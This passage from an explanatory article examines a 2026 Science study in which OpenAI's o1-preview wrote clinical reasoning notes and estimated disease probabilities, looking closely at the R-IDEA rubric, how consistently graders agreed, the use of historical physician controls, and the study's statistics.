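# How OpenAI's o1-preview Wrote Up Clinical Reasoning and Estimated Probabilities in the 2026 Science Study

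## What did the study ask the model to do?

Clinical reasoning is the work of getting from a patient's symptoms, examination and test results to a diagnosis and a plan of care. Researchers have tested computers on it since the 1950s, mostly by giving a program a written case whose answer they already know. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026. The study tested large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. It used the o1 series from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and compared the models' answers with those of hundreds of physicians. Much of the press coverage focused on one result from an emergency room, where the model named the right diagnosis or something very close to it more often than two physicians did.

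Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, did the study with collaborators at Stanford and elsewhere. The paper has 25 authors. Peter Brodeur of Beth Israel Deaconess and Thomas Buckley of Harvard Medical School are joint first authors, and Adam Rodman, Arjun Manrai and Jonathan Chen are the senior authors. The team submitted the paper on 2 June 2025, and *Science* accepted it on 23 February 2026. The funders are mainly the US National Institutes of Health, universities and private foundations, and do not include OpenAI. One author, Eric Horvitz, works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Rodman is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, a competitor.

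The study included six experiments, five of which used written cases. In those five, the model listed possible diagnoses and the next test for 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote up its reasoning on 20 teaching cases, chose next steps in managing five patients, worked through six diagnostic vignettes that have never been public, and estimated the probability of disease in five primary care cases. The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real emergency room patients. The model and two physicians each offered diagnoses for these patients at three points in the visit.

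The write-ups and the probability estimates tested the steps between the facts of a case and its diagnosis more closely than the other tasks did. Graders scored how well the model explained its reasoning in the write-ups, and the estimates required it to express its uncertainty in numbers. Of its 80 written responses, 78 got full marks, but its probabilities were only modestly better overall than those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

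### Writing up a case

The teaching cases came from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patient encounters for teaching and assessing clinical reasoning. Each case presents information in four stages, roughly in the order a doctor would learn it: the patient's complaint on arrival, answers to questions about symptoms elsewhere in the body, the physical examination, and the test results. The model wrote a response at every stage, so 20 cases gave 80 responses.

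Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues asked the model each time for a problem representation, a prioritized differential diagnosis, and a justification, according to a 2024 preprint of the same study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

A problem representation is a one- or two-sentence summary of who the patient is, how the illness has developed and which findings matter. For a man who comes to the hospital short of breath, a good one might be "a 60-year-old man, three weeks after a hip replacement, with sudden breathlessness, a swollen left calf and no fever". It would leave out unrelated details, such as his hay fever and an old shoulder injury. The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of diseases that could explain these findings. Here a blood clot in the lungs would probably come first, with pneumonia and heart failure below it. The justification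 explains how the findings support the list. Recent surgery and a swollen calf suggest a clot, and the lack of fever counts against pneumonia.

Two physicians graded the responses with the R-IDEA score, a 0-to-10 measure of how well a written note shows its author's diagnostic reasoning. The team also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared in the model's first list for each case. These are diseases so dangerous that a doctor should consider them even when unlikely, such as the clot in the example.

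The study compared o1-preview with attending physicians, residents and GPT-4. In American hospitals, a resident is a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty under supervision. An attending physician has completed that training, supervises residents and has final responsibility for the patient.

The *Science* team took these physicians' answers from a study of GPT-4 on the same cases, which Stephanie Cabral and colleagues published in 2024. A comparison group whose answers were collected and scored in an earlier study is called a historical control. Using one saves money and keeps the cases the same for everyone. But the old and new answers were graded on separate occasions, and a slightly stricter or more generous grader can shift a score even when the quality of the writing is the same. The team collected new answers from physicians in only one of the six experiments,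 the one in the emergency room, and the graders there did not know which answers came from a machine.

### Estimating how likely a disease is

The five probability cases were short descriptions of primary care patients. The conditions included pneumonia, breast cancer, urinary tract infection and cardiac ischemia, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle. The model had to estimate how likely the disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The team ran every case 100 times, which shows how much the model's answers vary between runs.

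The study again compared the model with a historical control, 553 clinicians from a survey that Daniel Morgan and colleagues published in 2021. They were 290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians.

The model had to estimate how likely it was that the patient had the disease now, and how far a test result should change that estimate. The patient's health is the same in all three estimates, and only the information about it differs. Some news reports described the task incorrectly. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) described it as estimating "the probability of a specific change in future health", and *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) referred to "the likelihood of future health changes".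 None of the six experiments had the model forecast whether a patient would get better or worse, so the study gives no evidence about that ability.

The pretest probability is the chance, estimated before a test, that a patient has a disease. The posttest probability is that chance once the result is known. How much the result should change the probability depends on the quality of the test, which doctors usually describe with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, so a test with poor sensitivity misses more cases. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, so a test with poor specificity gives more false positives.

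The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

A likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies those odds. Every test with a positive and a negative result has two of them:

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

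likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Suppose a patient has a 20% pretest probability of a disease and tests positive on a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The pretest odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4. Multiplying the pretest odds by the likelihood ratio gives posttest odds of 1, which is a posttest probability of 50%.

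Counting patients gives the same answer of 50%. Of 100 such patients, 20 have the disease, and 16 of them test positive. Of the 80 without it, 16 also test positive. That makes 32 positive results, half of them in people with the disease. Many readers would have guessed 80% because the test is "80% accurate", but that guess ignores how uncommon the disease was before testing. With a pretest probability of 1%, the same positive result would raise the probability only to about 4%.

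A posttest estimate can therefore be wrong because the person or model started from the wrong pretest probability, or because they gave the test result too much or too little weight.

### o1-preview and o1

Both tasks used o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. OpenAI designed the models in this series for problems with many steps by having them generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering. The team used the later o1 only on the emergency room cases.

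Press accounts confused o1-preview with o1. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* credited the emergency room diagnoses to o1-preview, while Rock-Torcivia credited the written reasoning scores to o1. These errors give the impression that one model both wrote near-perfect notes and beat physicians in the emergency room. The two models are closely related, but the study did not test either one on both tasks.

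According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down o1-preview on 28 July 2025, eight weeks after the team submitted the article and almost seven months before *Science* accepted it. Outside researchers can therefore no longer repeat either task on the same model through OpenAI's standard service. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that newer models, such as o3, have replaced o1-preview, and they expect newer models to do as well or better. OpenAI will also shut down o3 on 11 December 2026 and recommends a model from its GPT-6 series instead.

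### From "superhuman" to "performance"

The title of the December 2024 preprint began with "Superhuman performance". A June 2025 version kept the phrase, and in its conclusion Brodeur and colleagues claimed superhuman performance in differential diagnosis, diagnostic reasoning and management reasoning. In *Science*, the title begins with "Performance", and they conclude that language models show "substantial performance" and exceed human clinicians "across multiple domains".

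The preprint's abstract stated that o1-preview had brought no improvement in probabilistic reasoning over earlier models. The abstract in *Science* omits that sentence and states that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments", which is broader than the results support. On the six unpublished vignettes, the model scored about 20 percentage points higher than physicians who had only conventional resources, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.055). The model also did not list significantly more cannot-miss diagnoses than physicians on the Healer cases.

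Throughout the study, the model and the physicians worked from text alone, a limit that Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. Manrai told Harvard Magazine that practicing doctors also have to listen to the patient and read X-rays and heart tracings. In an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman said that the models are very good with information a physician has already curated, but bad at much of the work of gathering it, such as examining the patient or telephoning other people. This matters for the write-ups and the probability estimates because somebody had already chosen and ordered the relevant facts in every case. Brodeur and colleagues also accept that tidy teaching cases may make a model look better than it would with ordinary, messy records. Their cases came mostly from internal medicine,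 with some emergency medicine, so the results may not carry over to surgery or other specialties.

The model may also have seen a case, or a discussion of it, during training. The team tested for this on the *New England Journal* conferences by comparing cases from before and after October 2023, when o1-preview's training data end. Accuracy was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that this result makes such contamination unlikely but cannot exclude it. The check did not directly test the probability cases, which Morgan and colleagues had put in a public supplement to their 2021 article, about two years before the training data end.

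## What does the R-IDEA score measure?

Medical educators created the R-IDEA score to give doctors in training feedback on their notes, and adapted it from an older form for students. *The IDEA Assessment Tool* (Baker, Ledford and colleagues, 2015) described 15 items for teachers to rate in an admission note, which a student or doctor writes when a patient enters the hospital. IDEA stands for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives. Even trained teachers agreed only moderately on the scores, so Baker and colleagues recommended the form for feedback and low-stakes grading.

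In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2022) saw a likely weakness in the form, which did not describe what a weak or strong answer looked like. To fix this, four physicians at NYU Langone, a large academic medical center in New York City, read 90 notes over three rounds, met after each round to discuss where their scores differed, and wrote a description for every score. They called the result Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA.

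### The four parts

The interpretive summary is the problem representation that o1-preview had to write. It is worth up to four points, and each of the other three parts is worth up to two.

| Part | Points | How a note earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the chief complaint, the time course of the illness, and medical terms that sum up the findings |
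| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | One point if the list or its ranking is only implied, or if it gives categories such as "cardiac"; two if it names specific diseases and ranks them explicitly |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | One point for one objective finding that explains the choice; two for two or more |
| Alternatives explained | 0–2 | One point for one objective finding that explains the place of at least one alternative; two for two or more |

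A note gets the fourth summary point if it translates the patient's story into medical terms. A term can be one of a pair of opposites, such as "monoarticular" or "polyarticular" (affecting one joint or several), or it can unite several findings, such as "volume overload" for a patient whose body is holding too much fluid.

If a note lists findings without making clear which diagnosis they relate to, the grader may count them toward the leading diagnosis or an alternative, but not both. Two findings that support the leading diagnosis earn as many points as ten findings would, so the score cannot distinguish a good explanation from an excellent one.

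### Scoring a note

Here is an invented assessment of a patient with chest pain. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

> A 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has had chest pain for two hours. The cause is probably cardiac, because his troponin is high. A lung problem is less likely. The plan is aspirin and a cardiology consult.

The summary earns three of its four points, for the risk factors (smoking and high blood pressure), the chief complaint and the time course. It misses the fourth because "chest pain" is how the patient would put it. The differential earns one point. It has a clear ranking, but "cardiac" and "a lung problem" each cover many diseases. The high troponin earns one more point as the single finding in favor of the leading diagnosis. The note gives no reason for thinking a lung problem less likely, so it earns nothing for alternatives.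 The plan also earns nothing, because R-IDEA has no points for treatment. The total is 5.

A few more sentences would bring the note to 10:

> The pain is acute and substernal. The most likely diagnosis is a heart attack, and aortic dissection is less likely. His electrocardiogram also shows ST elevation, which fits a heart attack. His blood pressure is the same in both arms and his aorta looks normal on the chest X-ray, both of which count against dissection.

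"Acute" and "substernal" (behind the breastbone) complete the summary. The second sentence names two diseases and ranks them, which raises the differential to two points. ST elevation, a change in the heart tracing that often means a blocked artery, is the second finding in favor of a heart attack. The last sentence gives two findings against aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, so it earns both points for alternatives.

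The longer note would help a colleague more, but it could still be wrong. Equal blood pressures and a normal X-ray make a dissection less likely without ruling it out. The note would still score 10 if the man turned out to have a dissection.

The NYU panel graded real notes in the same way. They read only the assessment and plan, without the rest of the patient's chart, so they scored whether the writer had shown reasoning without checking whether it was accurate. Schaye and colleagues expected a supervising doctor using R-IDEA in practice to check both.

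A note can also score 10 with an incomplete list of possible diagnoses. The example never mentions a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors normally consider when chest pain comes on suddenly. The rubric describes a good differential as one that includes unlikely but important diseases, but its points require only one explained alternative. The *Science* team separately counted cannot-miss diagnoses, which measures part of what the score leaves out.

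### Testing the rubric on real notes

Schaye and colleagues tested the finished rubric on a random sample of 252 admission notes from July 2014 to June 2017. Thirteen internal medicine residents and 17 fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty after residency) wrote the notes. Shortness of breath and chest pain made up about half of the recorded complaints.

Three members of the panel each scored the same 50 notes, and their intraclass correlation was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). This statistic estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between notes rather than from disagreement among graders and other noise. Perfect agreement gives 1. The panel's correlation with the original IDEA form was only 0.55, but that estimate came from 15 notes and had a wide confidence interval (from below zero to 0.84), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

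The three graders had also helped write the rubric and had already spent three rounds settling their differences, so new graders may agree less. Schaye and colleagues tried it with other teachers, who found it easy to use after a 15-minute introduction, but did not report how closely those teachers' scores matched.

Later evidence from a second hospital suggests that graders can apply parts of the rubric consistently. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye and colleagues (2025) had one grader from NYU and two from the University of Cincinnati score the same 20 Cincinnati notes. The intraclass correlation was 0.83 for the differential and 0.84 for a score that combined the two explanation parts. The graders did not score the interpretive summary.

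Scores on the four parts are less consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha measures this kind of consistency. It approaches 1 when notes that do well on one part nearly always do well on the others, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. For R-IDEA it was 0.53, rising to 0.69 when the 2022 team left out the summary. The team considered summarizing a patient a different skill from ranking and defending diagnoses, which would explain a low alpha, and also suspected that the summary is harder to grade without knowing the case. The total combines at least two things that do not always go together, so two notes with the same score may have quite different strengths.

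The panel chose the cut-off by the Hofstee method. Each of the four physicians gave the lowest and highest pass mark they would accept and the lowest and highest share of notes they were willing to fail. Combining the averages of those limits with the actual scores produced a cut-off of 6, which 134 of the 252 notes (53%) reached. Snell, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 355*, a review for the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada, asked whether a note could score zero on the summary and still pass. It could if it got full points on everything else. A note could also pass with a perfect summary and a ranked list of diseases but no reason for any of them.

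Because the method uses the actual scores, a different set of notes could have produced a different cut-off. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* (2024), a pilot study that scored 100 human responses and 20 from versions of GPT-4, used a cut-off of 7 rather than 6, so "high-quality" reasoning can mean different things in different studies.

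### Where doctors lost points

The average NYU note scored 5.75 out of 10. Doctors did well on the summary, averaging 3.37 out of 4. On the other three parts, worth 2 points each, they averaged 0.99 for the differential, 0.88 for explaining the leading diagnosis and only 0.49 for explaining alternatives. They lost the most on alternatives, about a point and a half per note, which was roughly a third of all the points they lost.

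So the typical writer described the patient well but said little about why the illness was not something else. Schaye and colleagues attributed this to doctors spending less time on alternatives, and did not think explaining them takes a fundamentally different skill. A doctor who considers a dissection, rejects it for good reasons and writes only "heart attack" gets no points for that thinking. This matters when comparing doctors with a language model, which can write another paragraph in seconds.

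### Automated grading

Scoring notes by hand is slow, and the NYU group has spent several years trying to automate it. Their first program, trained on notes that people had scored with R-IDEA, sorted notes into high and low quality. It omitted the interpretive summary, which was too complex for the technology they had, so the maximum score fell to six points and the group set a new cut-off of 3. Given a random high-quality note and a random low-quality note, the program would rank the high-quality one higher about 88% of the time.

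In *Artificial intelligence based assessment of clinical reasoning documentation* (2025), the group ran this program on 37,750 notes by 474 residents at two NYU hospitals. A person rating one note every two minutes, eight hours a day, would have needed more than 150 days. The program rated 55% of the notes as high quality (64% at the Manhattan hospital and 48% at the Brooklyn hospital).

Note quality tended to fall as workload rose. After adjusting for the patients' age, illnesses and other factors, the group found that the odds of a high-quality note fell by 7% with each further note a resident wrote in a shift. The odds were 21% higher on night shifts, when residents have fewer routine tasks. During the first wave of COVID-19 in New York, from March to June 2020, 42% of notes were high-quality, down from 50% in the eight months before. A busy resident may think less carefully, or may think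 just as carefully but write less of it down, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The group cautions that a poor write-up does not prove that the reasoning did not happen.

Experience had a less consistent effect. Second- and third-year residents in Brooklyn were more likely than first-years to write high-quality notes, but those in Manhattan were not. If R-IDEA mainly measured skill at diagnosis, the more experienced residents would probably do better at both hospitals.

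In their 2025 study with Cincinnati, Schaye and colleagues tried to get more detailed grades from newer programs. The best one at NYU was a fairly small language model trained on the hospital's own notes. It was good at recognizing differentials that deserved zero or two points, but in initial testing it did barely better than chance on those that deserved one. The researchers again left out the summary, and they merged the two explanation parts because the models had trouble distinguishing reasons for the leading diagnosis from reasons for an alternative. They intended the programs for feedback to residents, where an occasional wrong grade does little harm.

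In *Increasing Feedback on Residents Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning*, Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues gave residents a dashboard of their automated grades. About 70% looked at it at least once, and residents asked for more specific guidance than "high" or "low". Many of the improvements they planned were in the parts where the earlier notes had lost the most points, such as adding alternative diagnoses and giving evidence for the ones they listed.

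Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, used AI to score 1,008 reasoning traces, the text that some models generate before they answer, with an adapted R-IDEA. The traces came from 17 models working on difficult blood cancer cases. The average score was 8.22, and 91% of the traces reached the cut-off of 6, even though the most accurate model got only 68% overall for its diagnoses and treatment plans. The models received 78% of the available points for alternatives, compared with about a quarter for the doctors at NYU.

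That gap is hard to interpret because a reasoning trace is not an admission note, the cases were different, and the team relied on an AI judge whose accuracy they checked against a single hematologist. In their review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) conclude that R-IDEA's reliability on text from language models has not yet been established. The agreement of 0.84 came from notes by residents and fellows, which varied widely in quality. Graders may find it harder to agree on how to rank notes that are all fluent and complete.

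Jiang and colleagues also point out that R-IDEA does not test whether the written explanation actually led to the answer, or whether the writer's uncertainty is well judged. A writer who calls a heart attack "most likely" gets the same points whether the true chance is 40% or 95%.

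## How did o1-preview's written reasoning score against physicians'?

Each NEJM Healer case had four stages. At the first, triage, o1-preview saw the patient's complaint and vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure. The 20 cases involved common problems such as sore throat, headache, cough and chest pain, according to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*, a summary of the earlier GPT-4 study.

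New information could change the ranking at each later stage. Suppose a 45-year-old man arrives with a slight fever and a cough that has lasted a month. At triage, pneumonia and bronchitis might top the differential. He then reports night sweats and weight loss, which move tuberculosis and lung cancer up the list. During the examination, the physician hears crackling at the top of one lung, and an X-ray shows a cavity there, so tuberculosis moves to first place.

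Two attending physicians in internal medicine, Evelyn Bin Ling of Stanford and Priyank Jain of Cambridge Health Alliance, scored all 80 responses with R-IDEA. They agreed on 79 scores, and Peter Brodeur resolved the one disagreement. In the final scoring, 78 responses received full marks (97.5%, which the *Science* article rounds to 98%).

Brodeur and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the two graders. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

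kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high when nearly every response gets the same score. If two graders each gave full marks to 78 of the 80 responses at random, they would still agree about 95% of the time on whether a response deserved them. Ling and Jain agreed on 98.75%, about three quarters of the way from 95% to 100%, so a simple kappa based only on whether responses got full marks would be about 0.74. The team used linear weights, which count a one-point disagreement less than a five-point one, and got a kappa of 0.89.

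That is a high value, but it depends on two or three responses. Nearly all of the agreement was on responses that both graders scored as perfect, so it is weak evidence that they would rank mediocre responses in the same order. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when scores are this lopsided. In the experiment with the *New England Journal* conferences, two graders agreed on 86% of the model's test plans, but their kappa was only 0.28.

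### The physicians' scores

The other scores came from a research letter by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). They recruited 21 attending physicians and 18 residents from two academic medical centers in Boston and randomly assigned each physician one of the 20 cases. GPT-4 did all 20. The physicians and GPT-4 received the same instructions to write out and justify a differential diagnosis at each stage, according to Mitchell (2024) in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, a press release from Beth Israel Deaconess.

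The table combines the full-mark counts from the *Science* study with the medians from the 2024 study, as reported in Healio's *Q&A* (2024). The median for o1-preview follows from its full-mark count. The last column shows the range of the middle half of the scores.

| Group | Responses with full marks | Share | Median score | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 97.5% | 10 | 10–10 |
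| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% | 10 | 9–10 |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% | 9 | 6–10 |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% | 8 | 4–9 |

The preprint's text gives the residents' result as 16 of 80, but its figure includes a total of 312 scores. The other three groups have 80 scores each, which leaves 72 for the residents. That is also the number 18 residents would produce with four responses each. The difference hardly matters, since 16 of 72 is 22% and 16 of 80 is 20%.

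The attendings' total does not quite add up either, because 21 attendings would have written 84 responses and the comparison includes 80. One attending's work is probably missing. Even if all four missing responses had earned full marks, the share of attendings' responses with full marks would rise only to 38%.

### Counting only perfect scores

The typical attending's response scored one point below o1-preview's, and the typical resident's scored two points below. The full-mark rates make these gaps look much larger. If ten doctors all scored 10 out of 10 and another ten all scored 9, the groups' averages would differ by one point, but their full-mark rates would be 100% and 0%.

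Cabral and colleagues used a lower cut-off, counting any score from 8 to 10 as high. They estimated the chance of a high score at 99% for GPT-4, 76% for attendings and 56% for residents. By that cut-off, at least 97.5% of o1-preview's scores would have been high. Its lead over attendings would shrink from about 62 percentage points to a little over 20, and it would have no clear lead over GPT-4.

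Cabral's team used a cut-off of 8, which was already stricter than the 6 and 7 used in other studies, and the *Science* team counted only scores of 10. A plausible reason is that GPT-4 had already reached a median of 10, so a lower cut-off would have left almost no room to show that o1-preview was better. But the stricter cut-off also made the physicians look worse, because a response with a good summary, a ranked list and one reason too few now counted as a failure.

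The medians have the opposite weakness, because they don't reflect the physicians' worst responses. About a quarter of the attendings' responses scored 6 or lower, and about a quarter of the residents' scored 4 or lower. A response could score 4 with a complete summary of the patient and nothing else that earned points. o1-preview's advantage was therefore mostly consistency, since it wrote a complete response almost every time, while many physicians did so only some of the time.

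*Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* similarly found that a version of GPT-4 with extra training scored higher than junior rheumatology residents on R-IDEA, and that its results varied less than theirs.

### Different graders, more than a year apart

Cabral's team sent the cases to physicians in July 2023 and analyzed the answers that October, according to The Harvard Crimson. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so Ling and Jain scored its responses about a year or more after Cabral's team finished. Neither Ling nor Jain was an author of the 2024 study.

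The graders in 2024 did not know whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written a response, according to Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight*, an account of the study by its co-author Daniel Restrepo. Brodeur and colleagues describe blinding only for the emergency room experiment. Blinding would have been hard for the Healer cases because all 80 new responses came from o1-preview, and there were no new human answers to mix them with. Ling and Jain, who graded these responses, were also co-authors of the o1-preview study. The model's scores therefore lacked a safeguard that the physicians' scores had, though this does not mean that Ling and Jain were generous.

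*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by a physician who writes as allenlimd, gives drift between graders as one of several reasons not to credit the model with the whole gap in the historical comparisons. The critique also says the physicians in those comparisons worked on different cases, but in this task everyone worked on the same 20.

If the 2024 graders had been one point more generous, at least half of the attendings' responses would have received full marks, instead of 35%. But the quarter that scored 6 or lower would have needed at least four more points each to get full marks. Graders are unlikely to differ that much when the rubric describes what earns each point, so a difference between graders probably cannot explain the whole gap between o1-preview and the physicians.

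More generous grading could more easily explain the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4. About three quarters of GPT-4's responses scored at least 9 out of 10, so graders who were one point more generous would have given full marks to at least that many. Nearly all scored at least 8, so graders who were two points more generous would have given full marks to nearly all of them. The team could have measured the drift in grading directly by having Ling and Jain score a sample of the old responses, unlabeled, alongside the new ones.

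Four of the 2024 study's seven authors (Cabral, Zahir Kanjee, Raja-Elie Abdulnour and Adam Rodman) also worked on the *Science* study. The overlap helped keep the studies comparable, since the new team used the same cases and adapted the old prompts. But it also meant that researchers who had already seen GPT-4 beat physicians on this task chose the same task to test a stronger model. Abdulnour works for the Massachusetts Medical Society, which owns NEJM Healer. In the 2024 study he reported that he receives no royalties from its sales, and the society did not fund that work.

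### Instructions, length and effort

The prompt asked for a summary, a ranked differential and a justification. These are close to the rubric's headings, so a writer who followed the prompt would have earned many of the points. The physicians had a similar advantage because their instructions also asked for a summary, a differential and an explanation.

It may still have helped the model more. "Humans don't read instructions, and humans cut corners," Restrepo told The Harvard Crimson. A language model that can follow the prompt will usually include every required part all four times in each case. A doctor who wrote a full summary at triage may see little reason to write another after the physical examination.

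Clear instructions probably helped the doctors too. Ordinary admission notes at NYU averaged 5.75, while the residents in Cabral's study had a median of 8. The comparison is rough because the cases and graders were different, but it fits the idea that doctors often leave out reasoning they can supply when asked.

The physicians' scores may also reflect how much they were willing to write, not only how well they could reason. They received the cases as a survey, with no patient to treat and no colleague waiting to read the note, so some may have stopped writing once the diagnosis seemed clear. An experiment that paid doctors for complete answers, or showed them the rubric beforehand, could separate effort from reasoning ability.

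Restrepo also argued that the scale favors long answers. "The more words you use, the more likely you are to score," he told the Crimson. In Mass General Brigham's account, he called this a central limitation of the 2024 study. He noted that GPT-4 wrote more than the doctors, and that experts in clinical reasoning tend to mention fewer but more important findings.

Brodeur and colleagues are less concerned about verbosity than Restrepo is. They acknowledge in the preprint that o1-preview tends to be verbose and that this may have raised its scores, but they add that length was not the main factor in the original studies of GPT-4.

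The rubric's caps on points limit how much length can help, and the invented chest pain note in the previous section scored 10 in fewer than 100 words. Length can help more in the *Science* study's management cases. One question offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests, as allenlimd points out, so a longer list nearly always scored higher.

Length probably helps most with R-IDEA because a writer who mentions everything is unlikely to leave out a scored element. Rodman told Healio that GPT-4 almost always picked out the relevant data and had good differentials, but that its answers were "a bit unfocused, sometimes overly general". A supervising doctor might criticize a resident for that, but R-IDEA has no penalty for length or lack of focus.

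### Four responses from each case

The team compared o1-preview with each of the other groups using McNemar's test, which pairs two responses to the same stage of the same case and counts only the pairs in which exactly one got full marks. Since o1-preview missed full marks only twice, the attendings can have outscored it in at most two pairs, while it outscored them in at least 50. A split that lopsided would be extremely unlikely if the two were equally good, and the P value was below 0.0001. The P values for the comparisons with GPT-4 and with residents were also below 0.0001.

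McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but these were not, because one doctor wrote all four responses to a case and each stage built on the one before. An attending who gave no reasons against the alternatives at triage probably gave none later either. Treating the four responses as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

A stricter check counts a case as a success only if all four responses got full marks. It can be done from the published totals, assuming one attending and one resident per case. The attendings had 28 full-mark responses, enough for at most 7 successes in 20 cases. o1-preview lost points on only two responses, so it had at least 18 successes. Even if the results are arranged as unfavorably for the model as the totals allow, McNemar's test gives a P value of about 0.007 against the attendings on 20 cases and about 0.004 against the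 residents on 18.

When the same check is applied to the comparison with GPT-4, which had enough full-mark responses for 11 successes, the least favorable arrangement gives a P value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The true arrangement may well be more favorable. Still, the evidence for o1-preview's lead over physicians is stronger than for its lead over GPT-4, both in this check and when allowing for differences between graders.

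The sample of doctors was also narrow, and a small P value cannot make up for that. All of them came from two teaching hospitals in one city. Each case had roughly one attending, so an easy case may have gone to a strong writer and a hard one to a weak writer, or the reverse. Cabral and colleagues reported wide 95% confidence intervals, of 51% to 100% for an attending's chance of a high score and 23% to 90% for a resident's.

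### Scoring newer models

The Healer task cannot show whether newer models are better than o1-preview. Even a model with full marks on all 80 responses would outscore it on only two, a difference that is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, P = 0.5). In DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026), Brodeur said that models now score so high on current benchmarks that there is "no more room to capture how it is they're improving". He called for more rigorous tests, and for trials that examine whether physicians make better decisions with these models than with conventional resources.

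The reasoning traces of the newer models that Braitsch and colleagues tested averaged 8.22, below the maximum score. That does not mean those models reason less well than o1-preview, because the cases were harder, nobody had asked the models to organize their traces for a reader, and the adapted rubric was more demanding in places. Its explanation part covered the mechanisms that link findings to a disease, and its alternatives part included evidence against competing diagnoses.

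The AI judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a human checked a random sample of 50 of its scores. No physicians wrote up the same cases, so the study can help rank models but cannot update the comparison between o1-preview and physicians.

Other tests avoid some of the problems with scoring prose. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by McCoy and colleagues that uses script concordance tests, in which a person or model rates how a new piece of information affects a possible diagnosis or plan. McCoy's team used its 750 questions, drawn from ten international datasets, to compare ten models with students, residents and attending physicians. Because the answers are ratings, a model cannot gain points simply by writing more.

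## Does a perfect score mean that the reasoning was correct?

Whether a written explanation shows reasoning, whether it is medically right, and whether it describes how the writer reached the answer are three separate questions. Suppose a doctor sees a band of blisters on one side of a patient's chest and recognizes shingles at once. She writes that shingles is likely because the patient is 75 and the rash is painful, and that an allergic reaction is less likely because he has taken no new medicines. Her note shows sound reasoning but leaves out the shape of the rash, which is what convinced her. If she had written that shingles is likely because the rash doesn't hurt, the note would show just as much reasoning but be medically wrong.

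R-IDEA does not check accuracy, so o1-preview's reasoning could be medically wrong even in the 78 of 80 write-ups that got perfect scores. The scores also don't show whether the reasoning was faithful, which is AI researchers' term for an explanation that matches how the model reached its answer.

### Mistakes in the 2024 study

Cabral and colleagues counted mistakes separately from R-IDEA when they compared GPT-4 with physicians on the Healer cases. Incorrect reasoning appeared in 13.8% of GPT-4's responses, 12.5% of attendings' and 2.8% of residents', according to MDedge. Based on the number of responses from each group, that is 11 of 80, 10 of 80 and 2 of 72. The headline of the hospital's press release, by Mitchell, described the AI as "just plain wrong" significantly more often, but that comparison was with residents, and GPT-4 had only one more response with incorrect reasoning than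 the attendings did.

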